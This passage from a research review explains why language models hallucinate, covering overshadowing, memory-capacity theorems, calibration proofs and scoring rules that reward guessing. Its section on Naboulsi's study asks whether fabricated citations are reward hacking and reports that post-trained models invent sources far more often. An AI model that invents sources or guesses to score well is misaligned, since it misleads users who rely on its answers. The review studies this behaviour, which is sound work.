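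The same mechanism does worst on arithmetic. The scores for "X+1=" predicted those for "X+2=" with a correlation of 0.93, but mainly by matching each number's score on one prompt to the same number's score on the other. So a model trained to complete "X+1=" with 5 also became more likely to complete "X+2=" with 5. It did not generalize to the right answer in any of the test cases.

This is good evidence for the shared-process claim, because the same kind of link produces both right and wrong inferences. But it counts against a simple trade-off between generalization and confabulation. If the link from Indianapolis pointed to the United States, the model would gain a correct inference and lose a false one. Larger Llama models had more accurate links between cities and countries, but their links between chief executives and companies did not improve in the same way, so increasing size alone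 does not fix every kind of link.

Ordinary post-training may not correct these links either. Peng and colleagues fitted weights to a base model, and those weights still predicted the model's scores after post-training. But that training was not designed to correct particular links, so the result does not show that they cannot be corrected.

The models' existing knowledge of words also affected which links they learned. The researchers replaced most of a Llama model with a single simple layer, kept its learned representations of words, and trained it to link cities with countries. The model extended the link to new people in 98% of cases when the pairs were real, but in only 23% when the researchers swapped them so that Shanghai was paired with Japan. The word representations evidently contained information that favoured true links over false ones, which the bare symbols in Huang and colleagues'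 proof could not contain.

### Common facts that crowd out rare ones

A model can learn a correct link and still give a more common answer. In Peng and colleagues' experiment, the model had a strong link from Helsinki to Finland but answered "Sweden", which had a higher probability to begin with. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of failure in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*. They use "knowledge overshadowing" for cases where a model responds to the common part of a question and neglects a rarer condition. When asked for outstanding female AI scientists, the model OLMo included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men.

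To control how often each fact appeared, the researchers fine-tuned models on invented statements in which one kind of answer was 10 to 100 times as common as another. They measured how often a model gave the common answer to the rarer question, relative to how often it gave that answer where it was right. For questions about where events happened, Llama-2-7B's rate rose from 51% when the common answer was 10 times as frequent to 74% when it was 100 times as frequent. The training data also included the rarer facts, so missing information did not cause these errors.

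This pattern resembles the fish example in the category adjustment model, where relying on the average improves most answers and distorts the unusual ones. If the common condition appears 100 times as often as the rare one, a model that ignored the rare condition would still answer 100 of every 101 training questions correctly.

Zhang and colleagues go further and describe overshadowing as a drawback that comes with generalizing well. The errors rose together with their measure of generalization, which is how consistently different training examples push the model's connections in the same direction. The errors also rose when the researchers increased weight decay, a setting that keeps connections small and often helps models handle new data. This is the most direct evidence for a trade-off in any of these experiments, but the measure is only a proxy for generalization. That is a serious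 weakness, because testing for a trade-off requires the share of new questions that the model answers correctly, which the measure does not provide.

They also report that larger models make more of these errors, and suggest that this is because they generalize better. Their figures give this only limited support. Within the Pythia family, models with 160 million to 1.4 billion connections averaged 77% to 79% on artificial sequences, and the 2.8-billion-connection model averaged 82%. Much of the remaining difference is between Pythia and other families, which differ in more than size.

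A follow-up, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, proposes a formula for the error rate R:

R = α × log(P / P₀),

where P is how many times more often the common fact appears than the rare one, and α and P₀ are constants estimated from the data. Each doubling of P therefore adds the same number of percentage points. The paper reports the same form for model size and for the length of a question relative to the distinguishing words in it. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", the single word "singer" has to compete with six others, and one model answered "Kim Jong Un". The formula cannot hold without limit, since it would eventually take the error rate above 100%, but it might help developers find risky facts before training.

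The same researchers also reduced the errors without further training. Their method hides a word such as "singer" and checks whether the model's prediction changes. If the prediction barely changes, the model is probably giving that word too little weight, and the method raises the probability of answers that depend on it. This improved accuracy by 13% to 28% on three tests. Since the method adds no facts, the models must have retained some of the information they had not used. Similarly, in Guerin and colleagues' picture test, seeing the original wrench again helped people reject a similar one.

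In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), Hu, Tong and colleagues tested whether newer models make such errors even when they know the relevant facts. They wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, added one fact that ruled out one of them, and asked the model to choose. They also asked about the facts separately. Across 2,925 questions, the error rate ranged from 2.5% to 37%, depending on the model and its reasoning settings. Many of the errors occurred even though the model had answered the separate questions correctly.

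Another set of 500 questions concerned everyday choices. One was whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking because the distance is short, even though the car has to be there to be washed. The Gemini model made 18 errors on this set, the GPT model 44, the Claude model 81 and the DeepSeek model 182.

Hu and colleagues explain such errors as a competition between two associations, in which the one that was more common in training wins. They assume that the details of the question do not affect this competition. Their account describes what happens when a language model neglects the decisive detail, but not why it does so. They expect fewer such errors when a model has seen both cues together in training and learned when each one matters.

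The questions were designed to trick the models, so the error rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. The differences between models are more informative. DeepSeek made about ten times as many errors as Gemini on the same 500 questions. If a model could avoid these errors only by generalizing less, Gemini should have been much worse than DeepSeek at handling new cases, and the results contain no evidence of that.

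### Human memory tests given to language models

Researchers have also given language models the word lists that lead people to remember "sweet". de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, put 12 lists into a prompt and asked six models, one word at a time, whether each word had been in the lists. They repeated the test with 30 versions of the instructions. Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, ran a similar test on GPT-4.1 with eight lists.

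| Model | Related lures accepted | Other unstudied words accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9B | 20% | 0% |
| Gemma 2, 27B | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 7% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 1% | 0% |
| Qwen2, 7B | 32% | 33% |
| Qwen2, 72B | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 11% | 5% |

People accept about 70% of the lures from the lists that de Langis and colleagues used. None of the models came close to that rate, and the larger open models made almost no errors. The smaller Qwen2 model accepted many lures but just as many unrelated words, so its errors were general and not caused by the theme of a list. Cao and colleagues call their GPT-4.1 result highly consistent with the human effect, which seems too strong for a difference of six percentage points, especially as two smaller open models in their study rejected every lure.

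These tests do not rule out such errors in language models, because the lists stayed in the prompt. A transformer can draw on every word in its prompt while it answers, like a person with the list in front of her. Sun and colleagues likewise found that the relationship between surprising words and spillover was much weaker when a text was only in the prompt. In a closer counterpart to the human test, researchers would train a model on the lists and then ask about them without including them in the prompt. Spens and Burgess's simulated memory did have to rebuild its lists from learned connections, and it often recalled the missing word.

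Models make humanlike errors about material in the prompt when there is enough material. Cao and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a list of 980 random pairs, each placing an invented object in an invented location, then asked whether particular objects had been in particular locations. Half of the questions paired an object and a location that had both appeared in the list, but not together.

When each object and location belonged to only one pair, the model wrongly accepted 17% of these false combinations. When each belonged to 20 pairs, it accepted 53%. It recognized at least 97% of the real pairs in both cases. It apparently treated a combination as familiar because its parts were familiar, somewhat as Carpenter and Schacter's participants placed a couch they had seen in a room where it did not belong. False acceptances also rose from 13% to 65% as the session went on.

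In a 1983 experiment that Cao and colleagues use for comparison, people's false acceptances rose from 9% to 22% as the number of pairs per item went from one to four, while their recognition of real pairs did not consistently fall. GPT-4.1's errors changed in the same direction, though it had far more pairs to keep apart. Because the pairs were random, the model had no rule it could correctly extend to new ones. It accepted false combinations because it failed to keep similar records separate, and this failure produced no correct inferences.

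## Why models guess at facts that follow no pattern

GPT-4.1 had the random pairs in its prompt, but a model asked for a stranger's birthday may never have seen the answer, and nothing it has seen favours one date over another. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) give a statistical reason why a model in this position tends to name a date anyway.

Their argument starts from the difference between predicting text and stating facts. In their example, Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday at Salumeria because the reviews were good. People often write sentences like this, so a phone that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is predicting well. But if the phone made up whole sentences of this kind, nearly all would be false, because Alexa Wilkins could have eaten far more lunches than she did eat. The first stage of training rewards a model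 for predicting well, and people then use the same model to generate statements.

### From judging statements to making them

Kalai and colleagues extended the argument in 2025 to errors of all kinds. They compare generating statements with a task that is in some sense easier, deciding whether a given statement is valid. If a model could generate every valid statement and no invalid ones, it could also be used to check any statement, because only valid statements would have a probability above zero. So if the training text doesn't contain enough information to judge some statements, a model trained on it should also make errors when it generates statements of that kind.

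To make this exact, they imagine a test in which half of the items are valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in real text, and half are errors picked at random. The judge accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. They prove that for any base model

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

- **err** is the probability that the model generates an error.
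- **err_iiv** is the share of the test that the judge gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
- **|V|** and **|E|** are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, counting only plausible ones.
- **δ** measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements the judge accepts and the share of real text that those statements make up.

The proof treats the judge's two kinds of mistake separately. If the judge accepts an error, the model must generate that error with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice the error's share of the test. If the judge rejects valid statements, the model must generate each of them with a probability of at most 1/|E|. But if the model is calibrated, all the rejected statements together are as probable in its output as in real text. The valid ones contribute at most |V|/|E| to that total, so the rest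 must come from errors.

Ignoring abstention, a person's birthday has one right answer and 364 wrong ones. If the training text never mentions it, a model that has learned only that birthdays are dates gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364. The judge therefore rejects every date, including the right one. Since the right date makes up half the test, err_iiv is one half. The formula then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365.

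### Birthdays that appear only once

To apply this to a whole training text, we need to know how often questions will be about people the text never mentions. Kalai and Vempala estimate this with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a text gives birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those mentions are of someone whose birthday appears only once. If we compare each mention with the other 999, then 200 of them, or 20%, are of someone the others don't include. So if the same sources produced one more birthday, there is about a 20% chance it would belong to someone new.

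Kalai and colleagues call this 20% the singleton rate. A calibrated base model should get at least about that share of birthday questions wrong, because it can only guess at birthdays it has never seen. The model could memorize all 200 singletons and make no errors on them, but their number indicates how many other birthdays are missing from the training data.

The formal result, which holds with at least 99% probability, is

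err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where sr is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. With a singleton rate of 20%, perfect calibration and a million examples, the guaranteed minimum is only about 8%. With 100 million examples it is 18%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model can keep its error rate to about 20%, so in this setting the singleton rate is close to both the minimum and what is achievable.

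Adding "I don't know" to the training text does not stop a model from guessing. A calibrated model abstains on a type of question about as often as the writers of that text do. Obituary writers usually know the birthdays they mention, so a model that imitates them will state a date whether or not it has learned the right one.

### What the proofs assume

The singleton result depends on several simplifications. Some of them only make the model's task easier than it really is, so relaxing them would not prevent a real model's errors.

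| Assumption | What happens when it fails |
|---|---|
| The training text contains no errors | The model may repeat errors as well as invent them |
| Training examples are independent draws from a source that does not change | Copies of one obituary can hide singletons, and facts go out of date |
| Users' questions come in the same mix as the training examples | Kalai and colleagues expect more errors |
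| Each fact has only one wording | Kalai and colleagues expect more errors |
| Wrong answers far outnumber right ones | The guarantee weakens, and for true-or-false questions it disappears |
| Each right answer is random and unrelated to the others | A model that finds a pattern can make fewer errors |
| The model is calibrated | The guaranteed error rate falls by δ |

In Kalai and Vempala's original version, the model generates documents, each with at most one arbitrary fact, instead of answering questions. In the simplest form, they assume that all statements missing from the training text are equally likely to be true, rather than that answers are random.

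Calibration matters most, because a model without it could make no errors. A model that only repeated sentences from an error-free training text would never err, and neither would one that always said "I don't know." Both would be badly calibrated, because they would give too much probability to a few statements and none to others that people write.

Kalai and colleagues give a reason to expect a small δ after the first stage of training. Suppose the statements above the threshold make up 60% of real text, but the model gives them 70% of its probability. Scaling all those probabilities down slightly would reduce the training penalty. If training ends where no such adjustment helps, δ must be zero. The argument assumes the model is flexible enough to make the adjustment, which seems a safe assumption for a large network.

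It is also a weak requirement, since a model that gave every date the same probability for everyone, including Einstein, could have a δ of zero. The direct evidence about real models is weaker than the mathematical argument. The well-known chart of GPT-4's calibration comes from multiple-choice questions, whereas, as Kalai and Vempala acknowledge, their theorem concerns the facts a model generates freely. The 2026 version of the later paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues), reports that follow-up experiments by other researchers largely support the link between hallucination, singletons and calibration.

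### Errors about facts that are not rare

Some notorious hallucinations don't fit the singleton account. Kalai and Vempala mention lawyers who paid a $5,000 fine after submitting invented court cases that they believed were real, and models have often invented academic references too. Authors want people to find their work, so a paper's title usually appears on a personal web page, in a CV and in several indexes. The singleton rate for references should therefore be low. Adam Kalai's dissertation, which three chatbots got wrong, probably appears in several places too.

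Kalai and colleagues attribute such errors to poor models, meaning the network represents this kind of information badly even though the training text contains it. Limited storage may also contribute. A database built from the same text would be more reliable, which is one reason to let a model look up references.

The simplest case of a poor model is the trigram model, an old kind of program that chooses each word from the two words before it. After "She lost it and was completely out of", it has to choose between "her mind" and "his mind" based only on "out of". If half of such sentences begin with "She" and half with "He", it will get at least half of them wrong. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, probably because it processes text in chunks such as "EEP" instead of letters. A related model, DeepSeek-R1, spelled the word out step by step and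 counted correctly. These errors come from generalizing too little, and a better model removes them.

### Tests that punish "I don't know"

In the second half of their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist after post-training, which is supposed to remove them, because of the tests developers use to compare models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know." Even a one-in-365 guess at a birthday then has a better expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its scale could still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contained a hallucination.

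On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than its GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answers almost everything and gets more than three-quarters of the questions wrong, while GPT-5-mini often abstains and makes far fewer errors. A developer who looked only at accuracy would choose o4-mini.

To change this, Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns none, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points (the 2025 version misprints it as 2), and for t = 0.9 it is 0.9/0.1 = 9 points. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is

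p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t.

| Chance of being right | Expected score, no penalty | Expected score, t = 0.75 | Expected score, t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 | 0.003 | −2.99 | −8.97 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

A model with 80% confidence in an answer should therefore give it under the first threshold and abstain under the second. Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea that some national exams have used. Kalai and colleagues add that each question should state the penalty, and that established tests should adopt this rule because developers give less weight to separate hallucination tests. Without a stated penalty, a model has no basis for adjusting how readily it guesses from one setting to another.

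The 2026 paper tests how scoring affects the appeal of a simple check for hallucinations. The researchers had four leading models of late 2025 answer all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. With the check, a model answered each question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. The table shows the results when the questions mentioned no penalty. The percentages of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores and may be off by a point.

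| Model | Correct, no check | Correct, with check | Wrong, no check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

Every model lost some correct answers, as premise 4 of the argument against training hallucination away implies, but each lost more wrong answers than correct ones. GPT-5's correct answers fell by seven percentage points and its wrong answers by 30. Many users would accept that trade, but all four models score lower when only correct answers count. Most of the remaining errors were ones the models made consistently, which comparing answers can't catch.

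When the questions did state a penalty, the check improved the scores of all four models at every penalty level. The models also abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering. Developers can also reward abstaining during training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance.

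### A price of generalization or its limit

When DeepSeek-V3 gave July 3 as Kalai's birthday, it had correctly generalized that a birthday is a day and a month, but it couldn't have inferred the right date from any pattern. One can still call the error a consequence of generalization, because a model that had learned no patterns could not have produced a believable date. Kalai and Vempala note that trigram models are calibrated word by word, yet hallucination was never a major problem with them because they mostly generate gibberish. Generalization seems necessary for a plausible falsehood, but it doesn't explain why the model gave a date instead of saying that it didn't know. Saying "I don't know" is also a general pattern, and a model can learn to apply it to people it has never read about.

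The mathematics also suggests that patterns reduce this kind of error. Kalai and Vempala's theorem does not apply to people who eat the same lunch in the same place every day, because a model can learn their habits and correctly predict meals that aren't in its training text. They expect models to hallucinate less if many people are this predictable. In their framework, the errors come from facts that a model can't infer by generalizing.

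A newer theorem, from Das and Srivastava (2026) in *Innovation*, seems at first to contradict this. Working in the same framework, they define innovation as the probability a model gives to statements outside its training data. They prove that a model that innovates will, with high probability, also hallucinate, even if it isn't calibrated. More training data alone does not remove the problem if the model keeps innovating. This would come close to proving the impossibility claim if innovation were the same as generalization.

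But the proof still assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Das and Srivastava explain that the framework doesn't account for meaning, and that a statement counts as a fact only if the source of the training text could produce it. Under these conditions, a model can't tell which unseen statements are true, so whatever it adds is a blind guess. Generalization in the ordinary sense is possible only where that assumption fails. A model that has learned to compare numbers can correctly state that 572 is less than 120,523 without having read it anywhere, and Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for errors about such facts. The theorem limits what generalization can do by showing that blind guesses are usually wrong, but it doesn't show that a model has to make such guesses in order to generalize elsewhere.

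### Whether a model that can abstain must hallucinate

According to OpenAI's summary of their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues expect that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no answer that anyone could find. But they say a model can decline to answer those questions, so it doesn't have to hallucinate.

Suppose a model says "I don't know" whenever someone asks for a birthday it hasn't seen, although people who write about birthdays nearly always state them. For these questions, δ, the measure of miscalibration in Kalai and colleagues' formula, is close to 1, and the guaranteed minimum error rate falls to zero. The model is badly calibrated in the theorem's sense because it no longer matches how often people write each kind of sentence, but its confidence is no less trustworthy. If it answers only when it is at least 90% sure, and at least 90% of those answers are right,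 a user can rely on it more than before. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration.

For arbitrary facts, abstaining also loses few correct answers. A model that guessed at 365 unknown birthdays would get about one right, so abstaining would avoid about 364 false answers and lose one correct one. Premise 5 requires a much larger loss. The difficulty is knowing which birthdays are unknown. A model that confuses half-learned birthdays with ones it has never seen will either withhold good answers or keep giving bad ones, and the theorem doesn't establish how well a model can tell them apart.

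Some critics doubt that companies will want models that abstain. In *Fixing Hallucinations Would Destroy ChatGPT, Expert Finds* (September 2025), Tangermann reported that Wei Xing, a lecturer at the University of Sheffield, sees no economic incentive for the AI industry to fix hallucinations. This objection applies to the remedy, not the mathematics. Kalai and colleagues partly share the worry, since they argue that a loss of accuracy discourages developers from adopting methods that reduce errors. Their new scoring rule would change how models rank on leaderboards, but it would not make customers more patient with "I don't know." In the 2026 paper, they also concede that tests without a stated penalty are closer to ordinary use, because people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be.

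Whether test scores cause hallucinations is a separate question. Santosh Vempala, presenting the 2025 work of Kalai and colleagues in a talk, called it "entirely theoretical." The later experiment with four models shows that accuracy scores would make a useful check look bad, but it does not show that such scores led developers to train models that guess. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) similarly points out that Kalai and colleagues name both ignorance and incentives as causes without separating them by experiment.

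Naboulsi tried to separate two possible causes of fake citations, ignorance and training that rewards invention, using 900 questions about law, science and medicine. Some questions called for well-known sources, some for real but obscure ones, and some for sources that did not exist. A model is unlikely to recall the right source in either of the last two cases. If ignorance were the only cause, models should invent sources about equally often in both. If training had rewarded invention, the rates should differ, because an honest answer would be different in each case.

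Across 12 versions of openly available models, the rate of fake citations was 4.8% before post-training and 56.7% after. Contrary to Naboulsi's prediction, the increase was not concentrated on the questions where inventing a source was most tempting, and adding three more models did not change this. In the clearest result, changing only the prompt to ask for citations sharply raised the rate of fake ones in post-trained models but not in base models overall. An automated judge that looked only at surface features preferred the post-trained answers 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations.

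These results fit the idea that training rewards answers that look well supported. They fit equally well with the simpler explanation that post-training teaches models to follow instructions, so they supply citations when asked. Naboulsi's conclusion about incentives is "possibly, but not proven", and he presents the study as a complement to Kalai and colleagues' argument, not a correction of it. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to change the reward during training and see whether fake citations become rarer.

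## What a model with limited memory must get wrong

A model that says "I don't know" only about birthdays it has never read must remember which ones it has read, and this takes memory. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, calculate how much. To make the model's task as easy as they can, they assume the training text contains no errors and let the model treat every statement it has not learned as false, so it never has to guess at anything new. This removes the cause of the errors in Kalai and colleagues' proof, but they show that a model with too little memory still accepts false statements.

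### Checking a list without storing it

They compare the model to a Bloom filter, a method from 1970 for storing a list compactly. Suppose a web browser has to check addresses against a list of a million dangerous ones but has no room for the list. The filter starts as a long row of switches, all off. For each dangerous address, a formula picks, say, seven switches to turn on. To check an address, the browser applies the same formula and sees whether all seven switches are on. A dangerous address always matches. A harmless one usually doesn't, but it will if dangerous addresses happen to have turned on all seven of its switches.

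The filter's formula scatters similar addresses across the row, so the switches hold no information about what dangerous addresses have in common. The false matches come entirely from storing a long list in a small space. A system can therefore accept false items without generalizing.

In Guo and Li's version, the list contains arbitrary facts, a small random selection from a huge set of plausible statements. The model must judge whether a given statement is on the list. Suppose it accepts every fact and a fraction q of the false statements. Any one setting of its memory accepts about a fraction q of all statements, so the chance that this setting accepts all n randomly chosen facts is qⁿ. To handle any list of n facts, the memory must have at least 1/qⁿ possible settings, which takes n × log₂(1/q) bits. (A bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice.) Each fact therefore requires log₂(1/q)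 bits, however long the statement is. With 10 bits per fact, the model can reject all but one in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, of the false statements.

The full theorem covers models that give each statement a confidence score s between 0 and 1. If P(s) is the share of facts that get the score s, and Q(s) is the share of false statements that get it, the minimum number of bits per fact is

D = Σ P(s) × log₂(P(s)/Q(s)),

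added up over all the scores. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if facts and false statements have the same distribution of scores, and it grows as the two distributions separate. Guo and Li prove that no memory can manage with less when facts are a tiny share of plausible statements, and that the best memories come as close to this minimum as one likes.

### Why some false statements get high confidence

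Guo and Li show that under log-loss, a standard training penalty, a model short of memory wastes it by giving middling scores to statements it only half remembers. For a statement given score s, the penalty is −ln(s) if the statement is a fact and −ln(1 − s) if it is false. The best strategy is to give every fact the same high score, give most false statements a score of zero, and give the remaining fraction q the same score as the facts. This takes log₂(1/q) bits per fact, as in the simpler calculation.

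Hedging doesn't help. If no fact gets a score of 0.4, every statement with that score is false, and the model could reduce its penalty by scoring those statements zero. The only false statements left with a positive score are those the model cannot distinguish from facts using its memory, so they get the same score as those facts.

That score can be very high. Suppose a model with 10 bits per fact takes a test in which half of the statements are facts. Of the statements it accepts, 1,024 in every 1,025 will be facts, so the best score for them is 99.9%, and the model is calibrated on this test. But if there were a million facts and a billion plausible false statements, the model would accept nearly a million of the false ones. The theorem does not cover how often a user would meet these false statements, which depends on what comes up in practice.

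### Forgetting some facts to hallucinate less

A model that follows this strategy cannot remove its hallucinations by answering only above some confidence threshold. They have exactly the same score as the facts, so any threshold that excluded them would exclude every fact too. A different model might forget some facts, or decline to confirm them, and accept fewer false statements in return. If it rejects a share f of the facts and accepts a share q of the false statements, the minimum cost in bits per fact is

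(1 − f) × log₂((1 − f)/q) + f × log₂(f/(1 − q)).

A model that accepts one false statement in 1,000 needs 10.0 bits of memory per fact if it forgets nothing, but about 4.0 if it forgets half of the facts. The table applies the formula to two fixed amounts of memory.

| Facts forgotten | False statements accepted, 4 bits per fact | False statements accepted, 10 bits per fact |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 16 | 1 in 1,024 |
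| 10% | 1 in 31 | 1 in 3,200 |
| 25% | 1 in 85 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 4.2 million |

This is a mathematical case for premise 4 of the argument against training hallucination away, for arbitrary facts and a fixed memory budget. A model that makes the best use of its memory can't hold back more false answers without holding back more correct ones. The limit applies to any method that ends in a decision to accept or reject, including a long chain of checks, provided the checks draw on the same memory.

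The table does not support premise 5, that the loss would make the model useless. With 10 bits per fact, a model that gave up a tenth of its facts would accept only about a third as many false statements. The tradeoff is a little worse than it looks, because the formula lets the memory lose whichever facts are hardest to fit in. If a developer with 4 bits per fact chose in advance which half to keep, each of those facts would get 8 bits, and the model would accept one false statement in 256, compared with one in 1,000 under the formula.

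### Random strings and book numbers

To test the theory, Guo and Li trained small transformers to recognize 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. The networks had between 8,767 and 33,085 parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They learned to give high scores to the listed strings and low scores to a constantly changing sample of other strings. Storing the list exactly would take about 58 bits per string, far more than networks this small can hold.

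As the theory predicts, most listed strings ended up with similar high scores, and some unlisted strings scored just as high. The scores fit the theory less well when training put little weight on the listed strings, because both sets of scores then spread out. In the main experiment, the divergence between the two sets of scores was about 12% above the minimum possible given the networks' penalties. When training put more weight on recognizing listed strings, the networks recognized them better but accepted many more unlisted ones. In one follow-up run, a network stored about 1.8 bits per string, and even the best possible memory of that size would accept more than a quarter of unlisted strings.

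The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a language model with 2 billion parameters, by training a small add-on and leaving the rest unchanged. The model learned 10,000 facts, which were either random 13-digit numbers or the ISBNs of real books. The false ISBNs began with real prefixes and had valid check digits, so the model couldn't reject them by their format. Across 12 runs, the divergence was 14% to 22% above the minimum. The model's earlier training helped it learn faster but did not noticeably improve the trade-off, even for ISBNs.

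These percentages show that the networks' errors had nearly the predicted shape. They don't show that the networks used their memory almost perfectly, because Guo and Li calculated the divergence from the scores and didn't measure everything the parameters held. The networks had also trained on the task the theorem describes, judging whether statements are on a list. A chatbot learns facts by predicting text and then writes answers, so the experiments don't show how many of its hallucinations come from a shortage of memory.

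### When the limit is weaker

The limit applies only to arbitrary facts. For example, a model that has learned how check digits work can reject most mistyped ISBNs without having memorized any real ones.

It also assumes that plausible false statements vastly outnumber the facts. If a person is known to be in a model's training data and the model only has to store her birthday, 8.5 bits are enough to pick out one day from 365. It is harder to distinguish everyone in the training data from everyone else. When Guo and Li shrank the set of possible strings until three in ten were facts, the task became easier and the networks' penalties fell.

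In practice, some falsehoods are also harder to reject than others, whereas in the theory they are all equally hard. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked models about obscure artworks and research papers, some real and some invented. The models abstained more often on the invented items and hallucinated more about the real ones. The researchers suggest that a real but obscure item leaves some trace in the training text, enough to make a guess worthwhile but too little for a reliable answer.

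### How much a model can store

The budget in the theorem is the information a model holds about the facts in question, which may be much less than its size suggests. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured storage by training models on invented biographies of up to 20 million people, with random birth dates, home cities, universities and employers. When each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter. A birth date, drawn from 67,200 possibilities, took 16 bits, or about eight parameters. At this rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined.

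Other measurements of capacity differ. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues had models memorize random sequences and found that they could store about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter for its small transformers, though that is the most they stored in the tests, not a proven upper limit.

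Current models have billions of parameters but still run out of room, because they store rare facts much less efficiently. Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored only 1 bit per parameter when they encountered each fact 100 times instead of 1,000. When the researchers mixed in seven times as much worthless text, storage of the useful facts fell to a twentieth of that. Marking the useful text, much as a website's name marks a page from Wikipedia, reduced the loss to twofold. The theorem gives the best result for a given budget, but developers can enlarge the budget for facts without enlarging the model.

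Model size still matters a great deal for obscure facts. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li (2026) describes asking successive models about Hackergame, a hacking contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024, GPT-4o correctly identified the contest but made up the names of its challenges. Nine months later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed 19 real challenges from a single year. Li then wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity and tested 93 models of known size. Each tenfold increase in size raised the share of correct answers by roughly the same amount.

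Newer models were not reliably better at these questions than older models of the same size. On reasoning tests, though, a 2026 model can match a 2023 model ten times its size. Li explains that better training can compress a skill into fewer parameters, but not a fact such as the founding year of an obscure museum, which the model must store. The scores count only correct answers, so they measure how much models know, not how often they hallucinate when they don't know the answer.

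### Whether patterns and facts compete for space

If learning patterns uses up memory that could have held facts, generalization may cause hallucinations indirectly. Guo and Li put the argument as a budget. When the facts are independent of the patterns,

bits for arbitrary facts ≤ total bits − bits for patterns.

They argue that training uses the model's limited memory for common patterns first, because learning these reduces the penalty most. They cite an experiment by Pan and colleagues in which a model with 253 million parameters was right about only about 40% of the invented people who appeared four times in its training text. A model with 7 million parameters got almost all of them wrong, but still wrote grammatical profiles of them.

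Patterns can also save space, however. A rule for addition replaces an endless table of sums. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorized individual passages until their capacity was full. Given more text, they stored less about individual passages and began to learn patterns that applied to many. In these experiments, a shortage of memory pushed the models to generalize, not the other way around.

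Barron and White (2025), in *Too Big to Think*, looked for a direct conflict between memorization and generalization. They trained transformers of four sizes on addition and subtraction with the digits 0 to 9, but left out 5+7, 7+5, 5−7 and 7−5. They also trained networks of the same sizes on 50 capital cities, and others on both tasks at once. Each network attempted each of the four missing problems ten times.

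| Approximate parameters | Missing problems, arithmetic only | Capitals, capitals only | Missing problems, both tasks | Capitals, both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 40 of 40 | 8% | 0 of 40 | 2% |
| 6,000 | 0 of 40 | 100% | 0 of 40 | 88% |
| 21,000 | 0 of 40 | 100% | 0 of 40 | 100% |
| 10.6 million | 0 of 40 | 100% | 0 of 40 | 100% |

The smallest model size was the only one that solved the missing problems and the only one that failed to learn the capitals. Barron and White conclude that the trade-off follows from a model's capacity, and suggest that cramming facts into a model may damage its ability to generalize.

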